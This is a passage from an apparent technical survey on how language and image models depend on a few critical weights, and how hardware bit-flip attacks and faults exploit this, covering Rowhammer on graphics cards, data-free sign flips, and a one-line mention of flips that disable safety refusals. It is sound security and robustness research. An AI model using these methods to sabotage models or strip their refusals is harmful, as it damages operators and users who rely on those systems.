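Each block adds its output to the running state, so a massive activation persists unless a later block cancels it. Sun and colleagues report that the middle blocks typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same entries. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks add a value of about the same size with the opposite sign. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports a similar pattern in the 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. The model's outlying values averaged about 41 and 52 times the typical size in two early layers and 50 times in a late one, but 5 to 10 times in most layers.

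Before each block reads the running state, the model normalises it:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)=\sqrt{d}\;\frac{x}{\|x\|}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries and $\|x\|$ is the length of the state. This gives every token's state the same length. If one entry is enormous, it takes up nearly all of that length and squeezes the others towards zero. The table shows this for an idealised state with 4,096 entries, all of size 1 except for one spike:

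| Spike before normalisation | Spike afterwards | Every other entry afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63.9 | 0.06 |
| 250 | 62.0 | 0.25 |
| no spike | – | 1 |

After normalisation, a spike of 1,000 leaves almost nothing of the word itself. Real models have a few spikes instead of one, but the ratios between them are fixed, so different words still end up with nearly identical normalised states. Sun and colleagues compare massive activations to extra model parameters because these activations supply the same numbers whatever the text.

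### Where unused attention goes

An attention head has to distribute 100% of its attention, even when no earlier word is relevant. It can still add almost nothing to the running state by putting most of its attention on a token that carries little information. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the first token, which contributes a vector of length 0.05, and 10% to words that contribute vectors of length 1. Its output has a length of at most 0.145.

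The constant signal makes the first token suitable for this. A head compares a "query" vector from the current token with a "key" vector from each earlier one, and the first token's key is almost the same in every text. Training can therefore set up a head so that most queries match this key by default. The first token contributes only a very short vector. According to *Attention Sink in Transformers*, the first token gets the most attention in 98% of heads in widely used language models.

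### Removing the first step

Su and colleagues tested the chain by removing the three super experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B and measuring the effect on the later steps. The massive activations disappeared. Removing the super expert from just one layer eliminated only that layer's contribution to them. Removing the super experts also reduced the attention that heads gave the first token by around 90% or more across the layers.

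The heads still had to put their attention somewhere, so heads that normally add almost nothing presumably began to copy information from irrelevant words into the running state, for every token and in many layers at once. The later layers had never received such inputs in training. But this experiment can't show how much of the collapse comes from losing the sinks, because it removed the experts, the massive activations and the sinks together.

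Yu and colleagues separated some of these effects in Llama-7B by deleting the super weight but manually restoring the massive activation in the layer where it first appears. Restoring the activation raised the average score on seven tests from 35.1% to 50.1%, compared with 70.1% for the intact model. By their calculation, this recovered about 42% of the lost performance.

The true recovery may be lower. On two of the seven tests, the published scores after the repair exactly match the intact model's, while the other five are still far below. The exact matches look like a copying error. Without those two tests, the recovery is only 31%. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also stayed extremely high, falling only from 1,211 to 721. The super weight must therefore do more than create one massive activation. Yu and colleagues point out that it affects the same entry for every token, so removing it affects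 the other tokens too.

Losing the sink at the first token may not always be harmful. Mistral-7B normally receives a special start token before the text. When Peng and colleagues left it out, the share of heads giving the first position more than 30% of their attention dropped from 87% to 2%, but the model's average loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. In contrast, deleting the super weight of a Mistral-7B model ruins the model. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the sink may have moved to another token, which this measure would miss.

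### Massive activations and sinks can occur apart

Yu and colleagues expected the attention sinks to vanish when they removed the super weight, but the sinks persisted even though the model no longer worked. Su and colleagues saw the sinks collapse when they removed the super experts, and they consider the super experts the source of both the massive activations and the sinks.

The two results may be compatible. Deleting the super weight shrank Llama-7B's massive activation by 75%, whereas removing the super experts eliminated Qwen3's. In the idealised table above, cutting the spike from 1,000 to 250 only lowers its normalised value from 63.9 to 62.0. The heads could still recognise the first token easily, but about four times as much of its ordinary content would get through. This is only a simple calculation, and the models also differ in design.

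Training experiments show more clearly that neither phenomenon requires the other. Sun and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one thing at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that use the first token as a sink.

| Change in design or training | Largest activation | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3,818 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
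| extra normalisation of each block's output | 520 | 44.7% | 9.8 |
| a fixed squashing curve instead of normalisation | 153 | 61.0% | 10.0 |
| training only on predictions after the first 1,024 tokens | 38,470 | 13.0% | 10.1 |

In the second and third rows, the largest activation falls by at least 86%, but the sinks remain. In the last row, the activation grows tenfold while most of the sinks disappear. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help a model ignore distant words when nearby ones are enough, which is less useful for a model trained only on long texts.

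*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) found a similar separation between large values and attention sinks in a pilot with small models. Changing how layers combine earlier outputs reduced the largest value by 60%, while attention to the sink rose from 18% to 20%.

Researchers agree less about whether models can do without normalisation. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that removing it eliminates these extreme values but makes models less accurate or less stable. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the squashing curve did not increase perplexity.

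All of these models were trained under the changed conditions from the beginning, so they could develop other ways to handle unused attention. A finished model can't do that when a part fails. It may depend completely on a massive activation that a differently trained model would not need.

### Gated attention

Gated attention gives each head a direct way to add nothing. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiply the head's output $y$ by a gate:

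$$y'=y\odot\sigma(xW_g)$$

Here $x$ is the current token's normalised state, $W_g$ is a learned matrix, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, and $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. When the gate is close to 0, the head adds almost nothing, no matter which tokens it attends to.

They compared several kinds of gate in mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters:

| Gate | Attention on first token | Largest activation, averaged over layers | Perplexity |
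|---|---|---|---|
| none | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.03 |
| on each head's output | 4.8% | 94 | 5.76 |
| on the information from each token, before the head mixes it | 29.7% | 125 | 5.82 |
| on each head's output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.92 |

Only the gate in the second row nearly eliminated both phenomena, and it also gave the best perplexity. Its average value was 0.116, so it suppressed most of the heads' output most of the time. Sun and colleagues got a similar result in their own models. A gate that responded to the current token cut the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.5% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 202, without raising perplexity. With a fixed gate, the sink ratio stayed above 40%.

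Kim, Shin and Park (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, offer an explanation based on training. When many later tokens attend to the first one, the training corrections from all of them flow back through it and add up. In Pythia-410M, a small model, a gate reduced the correction at the first token from about 25 times the average for other tokens to 6 times, and the largest activation from 320 to 67. Kim and colleagues argue that the gate weakens this build-up, which earlier research had linked to the growth of massive activations.

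Qwen3-Next uses gated attention, but no published experiment seems to have deleted the most influential weights, neurons or experts from a gated model and compared the damage with that in an ungated one. It is therefore unknown whether gated models still have single points of failure.

Gated models should be somewhat less vulnerable because their gates are spread over all the heads. Damage to one gate should mostly affect one head, whereas heads throughout the network rely on the same massive activation. But gated models still have some unusually large activations, and *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) warns that some tokens may still absorb unused attention in these models.

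OpenAI's gpt-oss models don't use this kind of gate, but *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) notes that each head has its own learned sink, which can take up unused attention without the first token. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) still identified super experts in gpt-oss using Su and colleagues' criterion, so experts may produce extreme values even when the heads have somewhere else to put their attention.

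### Redundancy and self-repair

Most parts of a language model can be removed with much less harm. Some contribute little or duplicate what other parts do. Others do contribute, but later layers partly make up for their absence, which researchers call self-repair. If deleting a part does little harm, that result alone doesn't show which explanation applies. Distinguishing them requires comparing what the part adds directly to the output with how much the output changes when the part is removed.

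Attention sinks create redundancy, because a head that puts nearly all its attention on the first token adds very little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this to decide what to prune. Its method removed whole layers amounting to an eighth of Qwen3-4B, and the pruned model averaged 57.0% on eight tests, compared with 31.2% to 54.4% for five other methods. *GatePrune* (2025) reports that attention in deeper layers generally contributes little compared with the state it reads, so engineers can remove some of those attention layers with little loss in performance. The same mechanism thus makes the model depend heavily on a few early parts, while many later heads can be removed.

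Normalisation is a simple form of self-repair. Suppose two parts each add 1 to the running state in the direction of the right answer, and the rest of the state has length 2 in an unrelated direction. The right answer then makes up $2/\sqrt{8}$, or 0.71, of the state's length. If one of the two parts fails, this share falls to $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, rather than halving to 0.35, because the state is now shorter and normalisation scales up what is left. Later blocks can also compensate. For example, a block that normally tones down a strong answer may do so less when the answer is weak.

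Neither kind of repair is likely to replace a massive activation. Normalisation can enlarge the remaining entries, but it can't recreate the missing pattern. The middle blocks normally write values hundreds of times too small at the affected entries. Later tokens can't restore it either, because the first token never receives information from them. The attention heads that might compensate for other damage are also disturbed, since many rely on the sink.

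Llama models can compensate for the loss of the start token. When Peng and colleagues left it out, the attention sink in Llama-3.1-8B was weaker in the first two layers but back to normal from the third layer on, because the first ordinary word had taken over as the sink. But that word still depends on the same early feed-forward blocks to amplify it, so this backup doesn't help if those blocks are damaged.

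## Attacks on model memory and hardware faults in service

In the removal experiments, researchers edited models on their own computers, but an attacker has to damage a model on somebody else's machine. An ordinary program can sometimes do this by exploiting a physical weakness in memory chips to corrupt memory it isn't allowed to access. Hardware errors also occur without an attacker.

### Corrupting memory without permission to write

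While a model is running, its weights sit in DRAM, the main working memory of computers and graphics cards. DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a cell, with the cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every row regularly. GDDR6, a common type of graphics memory, does this at least every 32 milliseconds. Reading a row makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a program reads the same rows often enough between two refreshes, a nearby cell can lose so much charge that its bit changes. Engineers call this effect Rowhammer.

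Operating systems prevent programs from writing to each other's memory. Rowhammer gets around this protection because the attacker only reads their own data, while the bits that flip are in a neighboring row of memory. The attacker has little choice about which bits flip, because only some cells are weak enough and their positions differ from chip to chip. To damage a particular weight, the attacker needs it to be stored in one of those cells.

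The weakness has grown as memory chips have become denser. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of accesses needed to flip a bit fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in the next generation, DDR4. Newer chips refresh the neighbours of frequently accessed rows early, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around this defence.

*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) lists ways to reach the weights besides Rowhammer, including compromised firmware, malicious devices plugged into the computer, and deliberate disturbance of a chip's voltage. Most of these require much more access than running a program does.

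### What one flipped bit does to a weight

Many models store their weights as 16-bit numbers. The format called FP16 has one sign bit $s$, five exponent bits that form a whole number $e$, and ten fraction bits that form a whole number $m$. For ordinary values, the weight is

$$w=(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\Big(1+\frac{m}{1024}\Big)$$

A weight of 0.5 has $s=0$, $e=14$ (01110 in binary) and $m=0$. Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025), in *SBFA*, use it to show how much depends on which bit flips:

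| What happens to the weight | New value | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| last fraction bit flips | 0.50049 | 0.00049 |
| second exponent bit flips | 0.00195 | 0.498 |
| deletion | 0 | 0.5 |
| sign bit flips | −0.5 | 1 |
| top exponent bit flips | 32,768 | 32,767.5 |

Flipping the top exponent bit adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by 65,536. That bit is 0 in every weight smaller than 2, which includes nearly all the weights of a typical network, so almost any weight can grow this much. A weight between 1 and 2 instead becomes infinite or stops being a valid number. Another common 16-bit format, BF16, has as many exponent bits as a 32-bit number, so the flip multiplies a weight by as much as in the earlier 32-bit example.

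The harm from deleting a link is limited to the loss of what the link contributed. If a neuron sends 1 through a link with a weight of 0.5, deletion lowers the next neuron's sum by 0.5. After the exponent flip, the same link adds 32,768 to the sum and outweighs every other input. In the theorems on failing neurons, deletion counts as a crash, and the exponent flip counts as a Byzantine failure with a very large limit on the wrong value.

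A sign flip always changes a weight by exactly twice as much as deletion does. Galil and colleagues use a standard approximation from research on pruning to estimate what this costs. At the end of training, small changes to a weight barely affect the loss at first, and the increase grows with the square of the change:

$$\Delta L\approx\tfrac12 H\,(\Delta w)^2$$

where $H$ measures how sharply the loss curves around that weight. Deletion changes the weight by $w$ and costs about $\tfrac12Hw^2$. A sign flip changes it by $2w$ and costs about $2Hw^2$, four times as much. This holds only for changes small enough for the approximation to work. For the seven critical neurons of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, reversing the outputs did far less damage than silencing them.

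### The first searches for harmful bits

In 2019, Rakin and colleagues showed that an attacker could ruin a quantized network by flipping very few bits. Their search uses the slope of the loss to find the most promising bit in each layer, tries each one, keeps the flip that increases the loss most, and repeats. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with about 93 million bits of weights, 13 flips reduced accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, equivalent to guessing among 1,000 classes. Flipping 100 bits at random lowered accuracy by less than 1%.

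The number of flips depended on which images the search used. For one small classifier with 8-bit weights, five searches with different images needed between 8 and 31 flips. As with the searches for critical neurons, none of these counts is necessarily the minimum.

Rakin and colleagues contributed the search, and *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) then used Rowhammer to flip the bits of quantized networks in real machines. Between 2 and 24 flips reduced each of 12 network designs for recognising images and speech to the level of guessing, usually within minutes. The attacker needed no special privileges but had to run a program on the same computer as the model, know all of its weights, and find out beforehand which memory cells could flip.

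This last condition makes the search harder, because an attacker can't use the most harmful bit if no weak cell can hold it. Yao and colleagues therefore restricted their search to bits that the memory could flip. They also found that flipping extra bits by mistake made the attack less damaging. The flips normally disappear when the memory is reset or the computer restarts.

### Sign flips chosen without any data

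Both of those attacks used sample inputs and many calculations with the victim's network. Galil and colleagues showed in 2025 that an attack can work without either. Their simplest method flips the signs of the largest weights in the first ten layers of an image classifier, without running the network. A second version runs the network once on random input to better choose which weights to flip. The attacker must be able to read and change the stored weights.

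After ten targeted sign flips, 43 of the 48 image classifiers tested lost more than 60% of their accuracy. ResNet-50 lost 99.8% after only two. Many networks tolerated as many as 100,000 random sign flips with no consistent loss. Larger networks were not reliably more resistant.

The damage from a flip depended on the weight's position as well as its size. In ShuffleNetV2, a compact classifier, the largest weights are in late layers. Flipping the network's largest weight reduced accuracy by only 0.13%, while flipping the largest weight in the first ten layers reduced it by 93.9%. Most of these classifiers begin with filters that detect edges and textures, and all later layers depend on their output. AlexNet's first layer was also its weakest in the removal experiments. A second flip in the same filter can partly cancel the first, so the method flips at most one weight per filter.

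In one odd failure, a network that outlines objects in photographs still traced a dog accurately after one flip, but labelled it as something else. Galil and colleagues had altered only the part that extracts features from the image, not the parts that draw the outline.

If a few weights are so critical, protecting only those might be enough. Galil and colleagues used their ranking to choose which weights to shield, then ran the 2019 search against the protected networks with up to ten flips. The table gives the share of accuracy lost:

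| Network | No protection | 0.001% of weights protected | 1% protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 88.9% | 58.8% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 93.9% | 39.1% | 1.3% |
| ViT-B/16 | 82.3% | 40.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 44.3% |

For ResNet-50, shielding about 250 weights more than halved the damage. Galil and colleagues write that protecting 1% of the weights defeats the attack on every model they tried, but in their own results MobileNet-V2 still lost 44.3% of its accuracy.

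### One flip in a language model

The same method worked on three language models, though less predictably. Two sign flips reduced the accuracy of the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 78% to 0% on 50 mathematics problems, and the model just repeated a single sentence. Both flips were in the down-projections of experts in early layers, where Su and colleagues had found the model's super experts. The other two models needed more flips. For Qwen3-4B, 30 flips in the first five blocks had almost no effect, while 14 flips chosen from the whole model reduced accuracy to zero. Choosing weights by size is therefore as unreliable for sign flips as it was for deletions.

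Galil and colleagues also explain how damage to one expert can spoil text that the model writes without using that expert. In one test, the damaged expert helped process the prompt but not the first several tokens of the answer, yet the answer was gibberish from the start. The expert had already corrupted the running states of the prompt's tokens, and attention carried those errors into the answer.

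Flipping the top exponent bit did even more damage. One well-chosen flip reduced all three models' scores to 0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B scored only 6% after one random flip of this kind, compared with 70% after 27 random sign flips.

An operator could detect most exponent flips by checking for extremely large weights. Guo and colleagues therefore looked for harmful flips that keep a weight within the normal range of its layer. Their attacker knows every weight and uses 200 sample questions to search for a bit to flip. They tested seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on two tasks, a four-choice exam and a test of whether film reviews are positive. In BF16, a single flip reduced every model's score on both tasks from between 53% and 96% to 0%.

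As in Qin and colleagues' tests, a score of 0% means that the models stopped giving answers the marking program could recognise. The results come from 100 questions per test and the best of three searches. But there was always more than one harmful bit; for the exam, the searches found between 8 and 53 in each BF16 model, any one of which would have been enough.

Quantized versions were somewhat sturdier. When Guo and colleagues limited the search to 8-bit weights, one flip was enough in 11 of 14 cases. But quantized models keep a few values in 16-bit form, such as normalisation weights, and when the search included these, one flip was enough in every case.

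Qin and colleagues found that related models can share critical neurons, and a bit that harms one model may also harm a related one. Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, searched language models for harmful bits, then flipped bits at the same positions in vision-language models built on those language models. In both kinds of model, the damage varied with how the bit was chosen. In some cases, one flip made a model tend to produce the same repeated string for different inputs.

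### Attacks on graphics cards

DeepHammer worked on ordinary computer RAM, but large models mostly run on graphics cards, which have their own memory. In 2025, Lin and colleagues demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card. They used an Nvidia A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out, and found eight bits they could flip in the small part of its memory they tested.

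They then attacked five image classifiers with FP16 weights, using four of these weak cells one at a time. The attacker's program had to share the card with the victim's, the card's error correction had to be off, and the software that assigns memory had to reuse freed space predictably. For each cell and each network, they made 50 attempts, each flipping a bit in a different weight, and reported the worst result.

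Two of the cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a weight. Either one reduced accuracy from between 57% and 80% to 0.12% or less, about what guessing would give. The other two cells lined up with fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. These results on a real machine show the same difference between exponent and fraction bits as the table does for a weight of 0.5.

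With one of the harmful cells, the worst result averaged a 20% loss of accuracy after two of the 50 attempts and over 99% after eight. None of the weak cells lined up with the top exponent bit of 32-bit weights, although Lin and colleagues expect a longer search to find one that does. They couldn't flip any bits on two other cards, an RTX 3080 and an A100.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) attacked the same kind of card, again with error correction off. They flipped bits in the tables that record which parts of the card's memory each program may use. An unprivileged program could then read and change everything in that memory. It copied secret encryption keys and the weights of a language model, and the attack went on to take control of the whole computer.

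They also reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to 0% by changing a single instruction in Nvidia's matrix multiplication library, which many models share. The neurons and links were intact, so this isn't structural damage as defined here, but users would see the same result. Checking the weights alone would not detect the attack, because it didn't alter them.

Error correction had been the main defence against these attacks, because it repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) overcame it in *GPUThor* by producing far more flips. On the A6000, they produced about 114,000 per gigabyte, up from 16 in the 2025 attack, and on a related card, the A5000, about 378,000. With so many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same block. The card can detect two but can't repair them, and three may go unnoticed.

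With error correction on, the A6000 crashed about once an hour during the attack. Lin and colleagues showed that an unprivileged program could still gain full control of the computer after about four days of preparation. The attack worked on four cards, all workstation models from one generation. It produced no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on cards with two other types of memory. One of these, HBM, is used in server cards such as the A100 and H100, so the demonstrations don't cover the hardware that runs many of the largest models.

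### Attacking a quantized model without knowing its weights

*Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents CoarseHammer, an attack that uses only the model's architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of its layers. Until then, the strongest argument for the safety of private quantized models was that an attacker had to know the weights.

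It targets the few values that quantized models keep at high precision, mainly the constants added to neurons' sums in image and speech networks and the normalisation weights in language models. These values take up very little memory. In the six smaller networks tested, the 8-bit weights held up to 99.8% of the bits, so a random flip almost always landed there and did little. In ResNet-18, one random flip in a high-precision value caused a median accuracy loss of 75 percentage points, compared with zero for a flip in an 8-bit weight.

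A bit flip in a high-precision value can do more damage than one in an 8-bit weight, for two reasons. First, the top bit of a 32-bit integer is worth more than two billion steps, while the top bit of an 8-bit integer is worth 128. The 32-bit steps are smaller, but not by enough to make up for the difference. Second, each high-precision value affects many calculations, so an error in it spreads through the network. In ResNet-18, a typical flip in a high-precision value changed 54% of the internal values by more than a tenth, compared with 1% for a flip in an 8-bit weight.

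A flip almost anywhere in these values is useful, so the attacker doesn't need a weak memory cell to line up with one particular bit. Abumandour and colleagues simulated memory in which only one bit in 100 million could flip. Three earlier attacks, including the 2019 search and DeepHammer, never succeeded there, while CoarseHammer reduced networks' accuracy to the level of random guessing in up to 84% of runs. Retraining a network on new data gives little protection, since it changes the values but not the layout.

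They also ran the whole attack on a real server, against six small networks and four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. Each model's median accuracy fell to within 2.2 percentage points of guessing. ResNet-50, the most resistant, fell from 96.1% to 13.4%, compared with 11.2% for guessing. The attacker still had to work out the model's architecture beforehand and run a program on the same machine, which had to have vulnerable memory. Earlier research had shown ways to work out the architecture by observing a shared machine or querying the model.

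### Faults that nobody intended

Chips can give wrong results without any attack. Engineers call this silent data corruption when the machine reports no error. *LLM-PRISM* (Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three causes of lasting faults: manufacturing defects that escape testing, weak spots that fail early in a chip's life, and wear. Some of these faults are permanent stuck-at faults. Others appear only at certain voltages or temperatures, so a chip can pass its tests and still give wrong results under a heavy load. Radiation can also flip bits temporarily, but *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) describes such silent errors as comparatively rare at ground level.

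A processor fault leaves the weights in memory intact but causes errors when the chip computes with them. Tyagi and colleagues simulated such faults in the circuits of Nvidia's H100 and found that the errors come in patterns. One fault in a multiplication unit corrupted small square patches of the result, always in the same bit. Another fault, in a unit for ordinary arithmetic, left most results correct but occasionally produced a huge error. A fault in a small store of recently used data corrupted a whole row of numbers.

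The best-known figures on how often these errors occur come from training, where thousands of chips work on one model for weeks. Altenbernd and colleagues cite reports that silent data corruption disrupted Google's training of its Gemini models about every one to two weeks, and Meta's training of a Llama 3 model six times in 54 days. According to Tyagi and colleagues, Meta used 16,000 H100 cards, so there was one reported incident for almost 400 years of running a single card. At that rate, a server with eight cards would have one about every 50 years, but a company with 100,000 cards would have one every day or two.

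This is only a rough guide to models in use, because the companies could count only the errors they noticed, and a wrong answer to one user is easier to miss than a disrupted training run. The errors are also spread unevenly across chips. Most chips may never produce any, while a defective one may corrupt results repeatedly until somebody finds it.

In experiments on models in use, researchers have mostly injected faults deliberately. Altenbernd and colleagues summarise several of these experiments. The harm a fault does depends on the model's design, the number format and the position of the faulty bit. Sun et al. found that random bit flips degrade language models' output more than researchers had assumed, and that larger models are no more resistant than smaller ones.

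An average can hide a small risk of complete failure. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports a test on OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, in which each bit had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to normal, but in 26 it rose above 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The tested layers have about 85 million weights, so each trial flipped roughly 200,000 bits, far more than ordinary memory faults would. But the paper also traces some of these failures to individual bits that could cause severe damage alone, and a single accidental flip could hit one of them.

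A random bit flip is more likely to damage a model that isn't quantized. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that almost half of the weights in image classifiers are vulnerable to a single flip of the top exponent bit. If so, and each weight has 16 bits, roughly one random flip in 30 would seriously damage such a classifier. With 8-bit weights, Yao and colleagues saw no loss of accuracy from a single random flip 99% of the time.

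A model can often recover from a fault during training, but the error can also remain in the finished weights. Altenbernd and colleagues injected repeated errors into the training of small language models. Only errors in exponent bits noticeably worsened the result, and nearly all of the lasting harm came from errors in calculating how to adjust the weights. Once they detected an error, repeating the last training step was enough to limit the damage. Tyagi and colleagues ran 7,664 training runs with simulated permanent faults. The models tolerated rare errors, but with some circuits and number formats, even a moderate error rate could make training fail completely.

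### Stuck weights and lost machines

On an ordinary computer, reloading a model repairs any weights that bit flips have damaged. This isn't true of some neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons. Many experimental designs hold each weight in a physical component such as a memristor, an adjustable resistor that keeps its setting when the power is off. A component stuck at its highest resistance passes almost no current, so the link is effectively gone. If it gets stuck at its lowest resistance, the link stays at full strength whatever its weight should be. Engineers then have to work around the fault, for example by retraining the network with the stuck weights in place.

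Dangarikar and Merkel's results for such faults varied widely from run to run, so two chips with the same share of stuck weights could differ greatly in accuracy. A manufacturer would therefore need to test each chip separately.

A large mixture-of-experts model can lose many parts at once, because operators often spread its experts over several machines. Suppose that eight machines each hold an eighth of the experts in every layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The model has three super experts, all in different layers, so if their positions are random, the chance that one failed machine holds at least one of them is

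$$1-\Big(\frac78\Big)^3\approx 33\%$$

If the other machines kept running without the missing experts, the model would have a one in three chance of losing a part it can't do without, and it would also lose an eighth of all its other experts. However, a dead machine is much easier to notice than a flipped bit, and an operator can stop the service or load the missing experts elsewhere. The danger is greatest in a system designed to keep answering with the remaining experts.

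### Would an attacker with this access bother?

In all the attacks described above, researchers damaged models they had set up themselves. These experiments show that such attacks can work, but not whether anyone has used one maliciously on a deployed model. In September 2026, *GPUThor* (Root, 2026), a post on the blog of the security company Kaspersky, still described hijacking a server through its graphics card as "largely theoretical". That is one writer's judgement. Even if there were no known cases, that would be weak evidence that no attack had happened, because restarting the program usually removes the flipped bit, and an operator whose model broke down once would probably suspect a software bug or a faulty chip.

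An attacker who can change the weights freely, as Galil and colleagues assume, has little reason to make the model write gibberish, because users notice immediately and the operator can reload the weights. The same attacker could instead steal the model or replace it with one that gives subtly wrong answers. An attacker who only wants to interrupt the service doesn't need to find a critical weight. In the GPUThor experiments, crashing the card was enough, and Lin and colleagues note that recovery on a cloud system can take up to 20 minutes each time.

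This objection is strong against attacks that assume write access, but Rowhammer doesn't require such access. In the GPUHammer and CoarseHammer experiments, the attacker was an ordinary user of a shared machine with no right to change the model. Such an attacker may be able to flip only a few bits in fixed places, and breaking the model may be the worst they can do. A flip in working memory also leaves the model's file on disk unchanged, so checking the file wouldn't reveal it.

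GPUBreach weakens this reply. On the same type of card, a few flips gave the attacker control of the entire computer, which allows more harmful attacks than damaging a model. Some attackers might still prefer to alter the model subtly. Lin and colleagues cite PrisonBreak, a 2025 attack that needs at most 25 bit flips to make language models comply with requests they would normally refuse. The model keeps working, so the operator has less reason to restart it.

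According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, the attack threatens single-user cards as well as shared ones if they run untrusted code, such as a downloaded model or software package. Code with the same permissions as the model can usually change the weights directly, so Rowhammer adds a new danger mainly where the operator has confined the code and the confinement would otherwise hold.

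The objection doesn't apply to accidental faults, because they require no access. They also aren't aimed at the weakest point, so experiments with random flips indicate their harm better than searches for a single fatal bit. Those experiments suggest that a quantized model will usually survive an accidental flip. A model with 16-bit weights is at greater risk because even a random flip can turn an ordinary weight into an enormous one.

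## Whether resistance to adversarial inputs carries over to structural damage

Adversarial training helps networks resist altered inputs, but it doesn't seem to help them survive damage. Three groups have tested this on small image classifiers. None found a benefit, and two found that adversarial training made the network more fragile than ordinary training did. But the evidence is limited, and some experiments in the other direction suggest that the two problems aren't entirely separate.

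*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (2018) treats an altered input as a kind of fault, but notes that modern networks may tolerate some internal faults and still fail on altered inputs. One might have expected a network that dampens errors to cope with both, since a wrong pixel and a faulty neuron each send a wrong number to the next layer.

### Altering the input and the weights together

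In *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, Tsai and colleagues attacked both at once. Their network had four dense layers of 128, 64, 32 and 10 neurons and recognised handwritten digits. The attacker may change every pixel by up to $\varepsilon_x$ and every weight by up to $\varepsilon_w$:

$$\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon_x,\;|V_{ij}|\le\varepsilon_w}\;L\big(f_{W+V}(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

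Here $\delta$ is the change to the input and $V$ is the change to the weights. Each of the search's 100 steps moves every pixel by 0.01 and every weight by 0.0005 in whichever direction raises the loss, then trims any change that exceeds its limit. Setting one limit to zero gives an attack on the inputs alone or on the weights alone.

When only the weights changed, the adversarially trained network did worse than the ordinary one. A network trained to resist weight changes was only slightly better than the ordinary one at resisting altered inputs.

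The two attacks also reinforce each other, because altered weights amplify the error caused by an altered input. Suppose the altered input shifts each first-layer neuron's output by up to 0.5, and the absolute values of the weights into a second-layer neuron add up to 5. That neuron's weighted sum then shifts by at most 2.5. If the attacker can also change each of the neuron's 128 incoming weights by 0.01, the total of the absolute weights can grow to 6.28, and the shift to 3.14. The weight changes can also add a shift of their own, even without an altered input.

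As a remedy, Tsai and colleagues add a penalty to adversarial training. The penalty is their upper bound on how far weight changes can move the margin between the right class and any other, so training tends to keep that bound low. They summarise each network's accuracy across all the attack strengths as an area under the curve. The best network with the penalty scored about 24% higher than adversarial training alone. The penalty may not explain the whole gain, since the two networks trained with it also faced weaker input changes during training (0.08 and 0.03 instead of 0.09).

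### Setting weights to zero

In *Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in Adversarial Settings*, Duddu, Pillai and colleagues (2019) had already tested the complete loss of weights, rather than slight changes to them. As the share of weights stuck at zero rose from 50% to 90%, the accuracy of their adversarially trained network dropped by 26.93%. The comparison network lost only 1.14%, but they had trained it with Tikhonov regularisation, a penalty they regard as good for fault tolerance.

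Duddu and colleagues compared adversarial with ordinary training mostly through an indirect measure, the gap between a network's accuracy on its training images and on new ones. They assumed that a network with a larger gap is less fault tolerant. On CIFAR-10, the gap was 17.2 percentage points after adversarial training and 9.3 after ordinary training. On Fashion MNIST, the gaps for a dense network were nearly equal, at 8.8 and 8.6 points. The gap is evidence of overfitting, but only weak evidence of how a network performs when weights are removed.

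Dangarikar and Merkel directly compared resistance to adversarial inputs and to structural damage in August 2026. Their digit classifier had three convolutional layers with 32, 64 and 64 filters, followed by a layer of ten neurons. Ordinary training took ten passes through the data. Adversarial training added five more, on a mixture of normal images and images whose pixels could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also made four pruned versions of the adversarially trained network by removing the smallest 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of its weights and retraining it. They then set randomly chosen weights to zero in steps, until they had removed 80%, and repeated everything five times from different starting weights.

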